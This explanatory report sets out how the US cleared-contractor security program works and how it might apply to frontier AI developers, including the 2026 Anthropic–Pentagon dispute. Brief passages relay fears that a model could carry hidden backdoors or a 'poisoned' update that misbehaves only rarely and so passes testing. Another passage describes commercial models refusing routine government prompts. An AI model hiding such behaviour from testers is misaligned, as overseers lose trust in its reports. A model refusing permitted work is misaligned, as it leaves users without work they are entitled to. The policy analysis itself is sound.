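# The US industrial security program for cleared defense contractors as a model for frontier AI developers

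## How a private company is cleared for classified work

Under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the United States government entrusts classified information to private companies. Before a company can do classified work, it must pass a government review of its owners, its senior managers and the employees who will see classified information. If it will keep classified material on its own premises, its physical security and computers must pass review too. Government inspectors continue to check the company for as long as it stays in the program. President George H. W. Bush set up the program in 1993, and its members now range from some of the largest American companies to firms with one employee and one contract.

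Several proposals would apply something similar to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their most valuable asset is the files containing their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot get the copy back. A foreign intelligence service that stole a leading model's weights would give its government all of the model's capabilities, including any in hacking or weapons research. The contractor program looks like a ready-made defense because it already protects information inside private firms from foreign intelligence services, and it leaves those firms in private hands. People disagree about whether to impose such duties on frontier developers by law, rely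 on voluntary arrangements and contracts, or use graduated vetting without clearances. Much of that disagreement arises because the existing program protects the government's information, and a company enters it only because the government has some to share.

### The order, the manual and the agencies

Classified information is information that an authorized official has decided must be protected from disclosure for national security. The official marks it Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could do serious damage, and Top Secret if it could do "exceptionally grave damage", and must be able to identify or describe the harm. Contractors never make this initial decision, but their employees carry existing markings forward when they use classified material to create something new, which is called derivative classification. These definitions come from 32 CFR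 Part 117, which sets the requirements for cleared contractors and is available online as the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

Before 1993, an estimated 21 agencies imposed separate security requirements on contractors, according to the preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), and even the type of safe a document needed could change from one contract to the next. In April 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the National Security Council to explore a single program that would improve security and save money. He signed the resulting order, Executive Order 12829 (1993), in the last weeks of his presidency.

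Under the order, contractors protect classified information to roughly the standard that the executive branch applies to itself. The officials who write the detailed requirements must weigh the damage a leak could do, the threat, and the cost of the safeguards. Bush's order also treats redundant requirements as harmful because they impede the country's economic and technological interests. As "executive agent", the secretary of defense issues the operating manual, inspects contractors, and decides who is eligible for access. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, monitors the program and reports on it to the president every year. A committee of officials and contractors advises on policy.

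When that committee met in March 2026, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, traced the order's outlook to the Cold War. In ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), Thomas recalls that Julius Rosenberg, while working as an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps, stole the government's secret plans for the proximity fuse from a factory owned by a private company, Emerson Radio. Thomas also said that ISOO was preparing recommendations to reform the program's policy, so some of what this section describes may change.

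For most of the program's life, the manual was a Defense Department publication. The department made it a federal regulation in December 2020, effective 24 February 2021, and gave contractors six months to comply. The rule also expanded what cleared employees must report and, for example, requires them to get approval before private trips abroad. This did not change how a company comes under the manual. The department wrote in the rule's preamble that firms must comply "when bound by contract", and a company that never seeks access to classified information has no duties under Part 117.

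The rule is arranged in the order a contractor would encounter its subjects. Section 117.7 covers the company's security officials and the government's inspections, and 117.8 lists what a contractor must report. The next four sections cover the eligibility of companies, the eligibility of their employees, foreign ownership, and training. Sections 117.13 to 117.15 cover classification, marking, and physical safeguards, and 117.18 covers computer systems. Special categories such as nuclear weapons data come near the end.

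Five cognizant security agencies run the program, each for the information under its control: the Department of Defense (which officials now also call the Department of War), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and, since 2015, the Department of Homeland Security. Most companies deal only with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It acts for the Department of Defense and 35 other agencies, and its work covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems on contractors' premises. A "facility" can be a headquarters, division, subsidiary or branch office, so the number of companies is lower.

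### A first clearance, step by step

Harrow Lane is an imaginary Ohio company with forty employees that sells scheduling software to airlines. A cleared defense contractor is building a mission-planning system for the Air Force and wants Harrow Lane to adapt its scheduler as a subcontractor. The job involves flight plans classified Secret, so Harrow Lane needs a facility clearance before any of its employees can see them. Despite its name, a facility clearance is a decision about the company as a legal entity, and the government considers the building later, if at all.

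Harrow Lane cannot apply for its own clearance, because section 117.9 bars any company from doing so. A government contracting office or an already cleared company has to sponsor it by writing to DCSA that it needs access to classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. Here the sponsor is the defense contractor, which must hold a clearance at the Secret level or higher. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) calls the next step "review and triage." Its staff check that the need is real and the paperwork is complete, look for early signs of risk, and start clearances for the key managers.

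This arrangement makes entry hard for newcomers, because a company needs a clearance to do classified work but needs classified work in prospect to find a sponsor. If a bidder has to read classified documents to write its bid, the rule lets a sponsor act while the competition is still open. Where bidders need no access, the contracting office sponsors only the winner, so an uncleared firm can compete first and go through the clearance process afterwards. That still depends on the customer having left enough time in the schedule, and a customer in a hurry has an obvious reason to prefer a rival that already holds a clearance. Subcontracting, the route Harrow Lane took, avoids part of the difficulty because the sponsor is a company that wants the newcomer's product.

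Sponsorship limits facility clearances to companies that need access to classified information. Other rules have the same effect by barring contractors from requesting employee clearances to build up "a cache of cleared employees" and from using their facility clearance in advertising. A frontier developer therefore cannot apply for a facility clearance just because its model weights are valuable. An agency or cleared company must first want to show it classified information.

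Once it has a sponsor, Harrow Lane assembles its application. It must exist under American law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct in its business dealings. It draws up a list of its key managers, which, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer for new companies, must give their full legal names, dates and places of birth, Social Security numbers and any clearances they already hold. The company submits two forms with the list.

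The first, DD Form 441, is the security agreement between the company and the Defense Department. By signing it, Harrow Lane accepts the NISPOM rule and agrees to inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so a contractor that finds the duties too heavy can leave, but it loses its classified work and must return or dispose of the classified material it holds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar form, while the Department of Energy writes the obligation into the contract. On the second, Standard Form 328, the company reports its foreign interests. Harrow Lane discloses the stake held by a minority investor in Toronto, and DCSA judges whether the investor could influence the business enough to require a mitigation agreement, which sets binding limits on what a foreign owner can see or decide.

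Cleared people must fill three posts. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the company's operations and cannot delegate accountability for them. The facility security officer runs security from day to day, and a third official runs the program for spotting insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. In a small firm, one person can hold more than one of these posts. Harrow Lane's chief executive becomes the senior management official and appoints the head of operations to the other two posts. Both are US citizens and apply for personal clearances at the Secret level. The company's other influential directors and officers must either obtain clearances too or be formally excluded from classified information.

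DCSA then analyzes the risks, settles any conditions with the company and decides whether to grant the clearance. It may, at its discretion, grant an interim clearance while background investigations are still running. If it grants a final clearance, Harrow Lane becomes a cleared contractor at the Secret level, and other agencies should accept that decision without repeating the review.

Harrow Lane learns which parts of the job are classified from DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification, which comes with the subcontract. The form identifies the items that need protection and the classification guides that apply to them. Harrow Lane's form might list routes and take-off times as Secret and leave the scheduling code unclassified. The government customer can add safeguards beyond those in the rule if the contract calls for them. Each new classified contract has its own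 DD 254, but the facility clearance carries over.

### Cleared companies, cleared people and places to keep secrets

Before a Harrow Lane programmer can open a classified flight plan, the programmer needs a personnel clearance in addition to the company's facility clearance. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a named person is eligible to see classified material. Harrow Lane first determines that the employee's access is essential to the contract. The employee then completes a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and supplies fingerprints and proof of citizenship. Investigators check the employee's background, in greater depth for Top Secret than for Secret, and the government decides whether to grant the clearance. A cleared employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which is a job-related reason to see that particular information.

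The two kinds of clearance depend on each other. An engineer who joins Harrow Lane with a Secret clearance from an earlier employer cannot use it there until the company has its own. An agency can still give an individual access outside the program, under its separate legal powers. A foreign national can receive only a limited access authorization, which covers a specific contract and goes no higher than Secret. It is available only when the person has unusual skills that the contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. If Harrow Lane's best optimization engineer is an Indian citizen, the sensible plan is to keep that engineer on the unclassified code.

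Under the eCFR text, a favorable decision on the company does not authorize it to store classified material, which requires separate permission. If Harrow Lane's programmers do the classified part of the job at an Air Force base, they follow the base's procedures and the office in Ohio holds no classified material. DCSA calls offices like this one "non-possessing" or "access elsewhere" sites. One DCSA center oversees about 5,000 of them, or 40 percent of all cleared facilities, according to GAO, and agency officials put the total number of access-elsewhere sites at about 8,000.

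Harrow Lane would face more requirements if it did the classified work at its own site. DCSA would have to approve its safeguards, and the company would have to store classified material in government-approved security containers, a vault or a specially constructed room. It would also have to check every container at the end of the working day and post notices that people entering or leaving may be searched. For a software company, the computer requirements matter most. Harrow Lane would appoint a qualified employee to manage the security of its classified system, and DCSA would have to authorize that system before it processed any flight plans.

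Small firms may soon have a cheaper option. ISOO's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) describes a pilot program, created by Congress in the 2025 defense authorization act, that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. Organizations new to classified work still have to find a sponsor.

### What a cleared company must keep doing

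A facility clearance lasts until DCSA ends it, and the company has ongoing obligations while it holds one. Every cleared employee receives a security briefing before first seeing classified information and training every twelve months, including a session on insider threats. Employees who do derivative classification must retrain at least every two years or lose the authority to do it.

Reporting takes more judgment. Harrow Lane must tell DCSA if it learns something that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability, though the rule forbids reports based on rumor. It must also report suspicious approaches to its staff, changes in its ownership or key managers, and any loss or suspected compromise of classified information. It must report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI and send DCSA a copy. US courts have protected contractors from employees' defamation suits over reports the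 government requires, which removes one reason for a company to withhold them.

The insider threat program is meant to bring together relevant information that different parts of a company hold separately, which can include security, cybersecurity and personnel records. Its senior official combines this information and reports signs that someone with authorized access may be about to misuse it. In a firm of forty people, the program may consist of one manager with a written plan.

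Harrow Lane also inspects its own classified work, systems and insider threat program at least once a year. It writes a formal report and keeps it for DCSA's next visit. The chief executive then certifies in writing that the inspection took place, the other key managers know the results, and the company has corrected the problems it found. DCSA also carries out its own security reviews, usually with notice, though it may arrive unannounced.

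DCSA's caseload in fiscal year 2025 included 815 security violations. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. At Harrow Lane, for example, a programmer might type a Secret take-off time into an ordinary email. If a company proves unable or unwilling to protect the classified information it holds, DCSA can revoke its clearance. A milder step, invalidation, stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the government customer agrees. DCSA can also end the clearance of a company that has done nothing wrong but no longer needs access.

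### Whose secrets the rule protects

Nearly all of this effort protects information that belongs to the government. Harrow Lane's commercial scheduler may be worth far more than its Air Force subcontract, but the company can protect it however it likes. Under section 117.13, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. If Harrow Lane invents something outside its classified contract and suspects that it should be classified, it must protect the invention provisionally and ask the interested agency for a decision. The agency cannot classify the invention merely because it is powerful. The notable exception is nuclear technology, where the Department of Energy may classify certain atomic data that private parties generate on their own.

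The program's defenses against theft also focus on the government's information rather than the company's own. When hackers break into a cleared defense contractor, the Defense Department can ask for access to the company's equipment to investigate. The contractor has to grant only the access needed to determine whether the intruders took information created by or for the department, and what they took. Harm to a contractor's own information counts as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the contractor's duty to protect classified information. The duty to report espionage to the FBI is broader, covering suspected spying at any of the company's locations, whether or not classified material is involved. But this duty only requires the company to report theft, not to take steps to prevent it.

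A frontier developer could therefore hold a facility clearance, send cleared engineers to a government site and pass every inspection while keeping its model weights on a commercial server that DCSA inspectors have no duty to examine. They would have that duty only if the weights contained classified information or the government owned or controlled them.

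## Frontier developers in classified government work since 2024

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, holds a facility clearance, which DCSA granted at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. But its Claude models reached the military's classified networks through other companies that already had clearances and approved systems. A developer that supplies a model through such a partner can leave most of the security duties to the partner.

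### From one supplier to several

In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the software contractor Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that the Defense Department had accredited for information up to Secret. The department also used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, from March 2025, again through partners. The March 2025 date comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The ruling gives a detailed public account of how the military used Claude.

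Government customers want their own models partly because commercial ones refuse requests that are routine in government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

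In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each agreement was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, Biddle wrote in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

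OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. By September, military users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, were working with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary in charge of research and engineering (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for unclassified work, when ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

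### Hosted models and cleared developers

When a partner hosts a model for classified work, the partner is responsible for complying with the NISPOM rule. Inspectors check the partner's premises and systems, and the partner's cleared staff maintain the machines that hold users' prompts. The developer gives the partner a copy of the model's weights. The developer's employees see nothing classified, so they need no clearances, like those of a company that sells safes to a cleared contractor.

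Anthropic was not closely involved in the classified work for which it supplied models. Before each new Claude model went into service, the cloud provider and the department tested it on prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic responded to the department's feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once a model was installed, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which then went through the same tests.

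A facility clearance lets more of the work be done by the developer's own staff. An engineer with a personnel clearance could, for example, read the classified reports that a model had summarized badly and work out why. The company must also take on a cleared contractor's duties itself. Anthropic must have had a sponsor for its clearance, either an agency or a cleared contractor. The clearance is separate from the approvals that Claude received in June 2025 under FedRAMP, the government's program for vetting cloud services. Those approvals were for a product and covered only unclassified information, including the sensitive kind that agencies call "controlled".

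For Anthropic, both arrangements are on the public record. Michael's remarks indicate that ChatGPT and Grok are on Palantir's Maven, so OpenAI and xAI rely on a host for at least part of their classified work. The Intercept's documents also include one contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. In September 2026, the outlet was still waiting for the other three developers' equivalent contracts. The evidence is thinnest for Google, because Gemini's presence on GenAI.mil does not show how it would reach a classified network. The available evidence does not establish whether OpenAI, Google or xAI holds its own facility clearance. Contractors may not use their clearances in advertising, so a company's silence would prove little.

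### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for some work forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

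In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a use Anthropic thought dangerous could still be lawful. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

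The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). It objected to a supplier having any say at all. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company, in real time, to get an exception to one of its limits. Officers who depend on a model in combat have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Thayer (2026) made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon's side. Thayer argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful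 uses creates uncertainty in operations, and that the military should not have to accept it.

Parnell's assurance narrowed the disagreement without ending it, because the government interprets the law it promises to follow and can change its interpretation. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should set the limits on government use of AI, rather than the developer, the executive branch or the courts. The administration set out its position in June 2026 in a presidential memorandum directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

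Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

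Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. If that ban had lasted, it would have affected far more than Claude's military uses. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

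### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these are separate legal powers. It had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

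Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also cited the company's terms of service, its press statements, and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Two days after the memorandum, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

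Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The section 3252 designation also did not meet the law's requirements. The law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Department regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth had no legal power to order other contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and left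 the department free to choose another supplier.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin concluded that only distrust of Anthropic remained, and that this distrust came largely from the company's public criticism.

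The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation and was far more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

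The judges had signaled their disagreement at oral argument in May. Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had discounted the same opacity because it is common to every supplier's models. Katsas and Rao saw it as a reason to let the secretary reject a supplier he did not trust. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision at the argument and later dissented.

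CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The government had also appealed Lin's March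 injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 5 March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, shortly after that deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael also said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. But Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

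### What the deployments leave uncovered

All of these arrangements protect the copy of a model that runs on a classified network, behind approved systems and cleared staff. The developer keeps other copies for training and for serving commercial customers, on servers that normally fall outside the NISPOM rule. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a leading model's capabilities, rather than the military's prompts, would do better to steal the weights from those servers.

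Hosting leaves this side entirely to the developer. A facility clearance of its own adds little protection here beyond the duty to report suspected espionage. If a developer trained a model on classified data, the weights might contain classified information and so could come under the rule. The rule would then cover that model but would not change how the commercial model is protected.

Tampering could also happen before a model reaches a classified system. The "poisoned" update that the government feared from Anthropic would have to come out of the company's own training process. A spy on the staff or a hacker in the training computers could cause the same harm without the company's knowledge, at OpenAI, Google or xAI as easily as at Anthropic. The Pentagon replaced the supplier it distrusted, but the change did not require anyone to inspect how the replacements train their models. The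 remaining safeguard is testing before installation. Testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will meet, so a model that misbehaves in rare circumstances could pass.

A contract could require better security during training, but the requirement would normally end when the customer left. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. Any protections for Anthropic's commercial weights that depended on that work could have lapsed with it, even though the weights remained just as useful to a thief.

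## The case for requiring contractor-style security of frontier developers

A legal duty to protect model weights would bind a developer whether or not it had a government customer. Supporters argue that the most advanced models are strategic assets, that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal them, and that competition leads developers to spend too little on preventing theft. They also argue that the United States already knows how to make private firms guard secrets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urges Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision".

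### Strategic value and underinvestment

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. He thought that developers might build human-level AI within three or four years and that its secrets deserved the same protection as "B-21 bomber or Columbia-class submarine blueprints".

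A thief who takes a model's weights gets the finished model, but one who learns the methods behind it, which Aschenbrenner called algorithmic secrets, can train new models more cheaply. He estimated that these methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He also thought they needed protection sooner, because stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would have gained China little, while developers were already working out the methods for far stronger systems. Methods are also harder to protect than files. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites researchers who said that one expert could pass a valuable insight to another in a ten-minute conversation.

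Aschenbrenner described weak security as a "tragedy of the commons". If strict security slows a developer's research by 10 percent, that developer alone bears the delay and loses ground to its rivals. If a foreign government steals its model, much of the harm falls on others, including rivals who lose their lead and victims of any attacks the model makes possible. A security budget that makes sense for a company's shareholders can therefore be too small for the country. A rule that slowed every American developer equally would keep careful developers from falling behind their American rivals.

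This reasoning holds even if developers take security seriously. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, quotes Anthropic's chief information security officer, who estimated in 2023 that protecting the weights file took up almost half of the job. But Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, found disagreement about why security still falls short. They believe that most executives underestimate what state spies can do. A former OpenAI researcher instead guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but had calculated that better security could make them lose the race, while bad security would bring at most a light penalty. Regular threat briefings, which Harris and Harris recommend, might fix ignorance, but they would change little if the researcher is right, and the case for compulsion would then be much stronger.

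Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches the same conclusion using a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth levels are meant to defend against states. Belfield judged that no company had reached the third level at the time. He expects none to adopt the top levels "unless they and their competitors are all required and assisted" to do so.

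### The evidence of theft

Harris and Harris give an alarming account of developers' security. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading developers, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking operations for governments. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators. One estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months.

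The pair concluded that all the American frontier developers are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most sensitive secrets. The researcher said managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that the pair learned of an attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data center.

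Outsiders can check little of what Harris and Harris report, because their sources are anonymous and they redacted many passages. Mahmood, citing Harris and Harris, told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) relies on them for much of its description of the developers' weaknesses. The three works are therefore not three independent confirmations. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most developers had improved their security somewhat since early 2024.

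In 2026, officials began to accuse China publicly. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign groups, mainly Chinese, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals. This suggests they were made by distillation, because stolen weights would reproduce a model exactly. In distillation, a company sends another firm's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mahmood cites Anthropic's report of attacks that generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Clearances and guarded server rooms would not stop this, because the attackers use the service the developer sells to the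 public.

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence officers today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. The former officials wanted intelligence agencies to put more resources into protecting the companies, as Defense One reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Congress could grant that request without imposing new duties on developers. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, also wants national security agencies to advise and assist companies that ask for help against distillation.

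The executive order of 2 June created only a voluntary framework for working with the government before a model's release, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, as Stiffler reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). By then, the practice may have become stricter than the order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

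### Clearing people, clearing companies and classifying weights

Supporters of a legal duty point to existing security precedents. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, observes that the United States already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. Aschenbrenner argues that only the government has the legal powers and experience to stop another state's spies. A security expert told him that even a private company's crash effort to protect its model weights would probably fail if stealing them were China's top priority.

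"Contractor-style security" can mean clearing a developer's employees, clearing the company itself, or classifying its weights. The government could clear employees without doing the other two, and each measure would stop different kinds of theft.

Personnel vetting is aimed at insiders, who can leave with a method in their heads. Harris and Harris want every member of a national AI project to hold a clearance, granted through a better process than the ordinary one for Top Secret, which their sources said was slow and missed much publicly available information. They suggest an executive order that would tie participation in the project to the results and let developers hire and dismiss people based on the checks without facing wrongful termination suits. Belfield gives another reason to involve the government. American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government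 requires it, so a company that copied the contractor program's citizenship rules on its own could break the law.

The number of people who need the strictest vetting might be manageable. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens at each developer needed the details of any given breakthrough, although thousands across the industry had access to important secrets. But vetting does little against outside hackers, and it would need a new legal purpose because a developer's commercial weights are not classified.

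Without individual vetting, the government has resorted to restricting access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. Anthropic then suspended the models for all customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Applying the program's company-level duties to frontier developers would make named managers answerable for security, open the premises to inspectors and put the owners under review. Reviewing owners matters because outsiders can gain access to a company's technology through investment as well as spying. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China's campaign to obtain technology also uses commercial investments, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*.

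An ordinary facility clearance does not cover commercial weights, so lawmakers would have to attach the security duties to the weights themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to that design, which resembles the government-enforced standards regime among RAND's options. Under its plan, federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check protection against both theft and misuse. One precedent is the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff in weapons plants to oversee production. The plan does not call for employee clearances.

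Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies together train the largest models at data centers on American soil, where American national security agencies, rather than the companies, would handle physical, computer and personnel security. Companies would have a strong reason to join, because the partnership would get preferential access to the most advanced chips. Their engineers would be in much the same position as Harrow Lane's programmers at the Air Force base. Harris and Harris also expect any national project to be a public-private partnership, with the government supervising security but leaving daily operations to others.

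Arnold's proposal goes furthest, with rules that depend on a model's risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would face mandatory safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would require government-audited data centers and cleared staff, and a new classification system would make the models and the methods for building them state secrets. A task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between risk levels, using traits such as a model's capacity for strategic planning and autonomous decisions.

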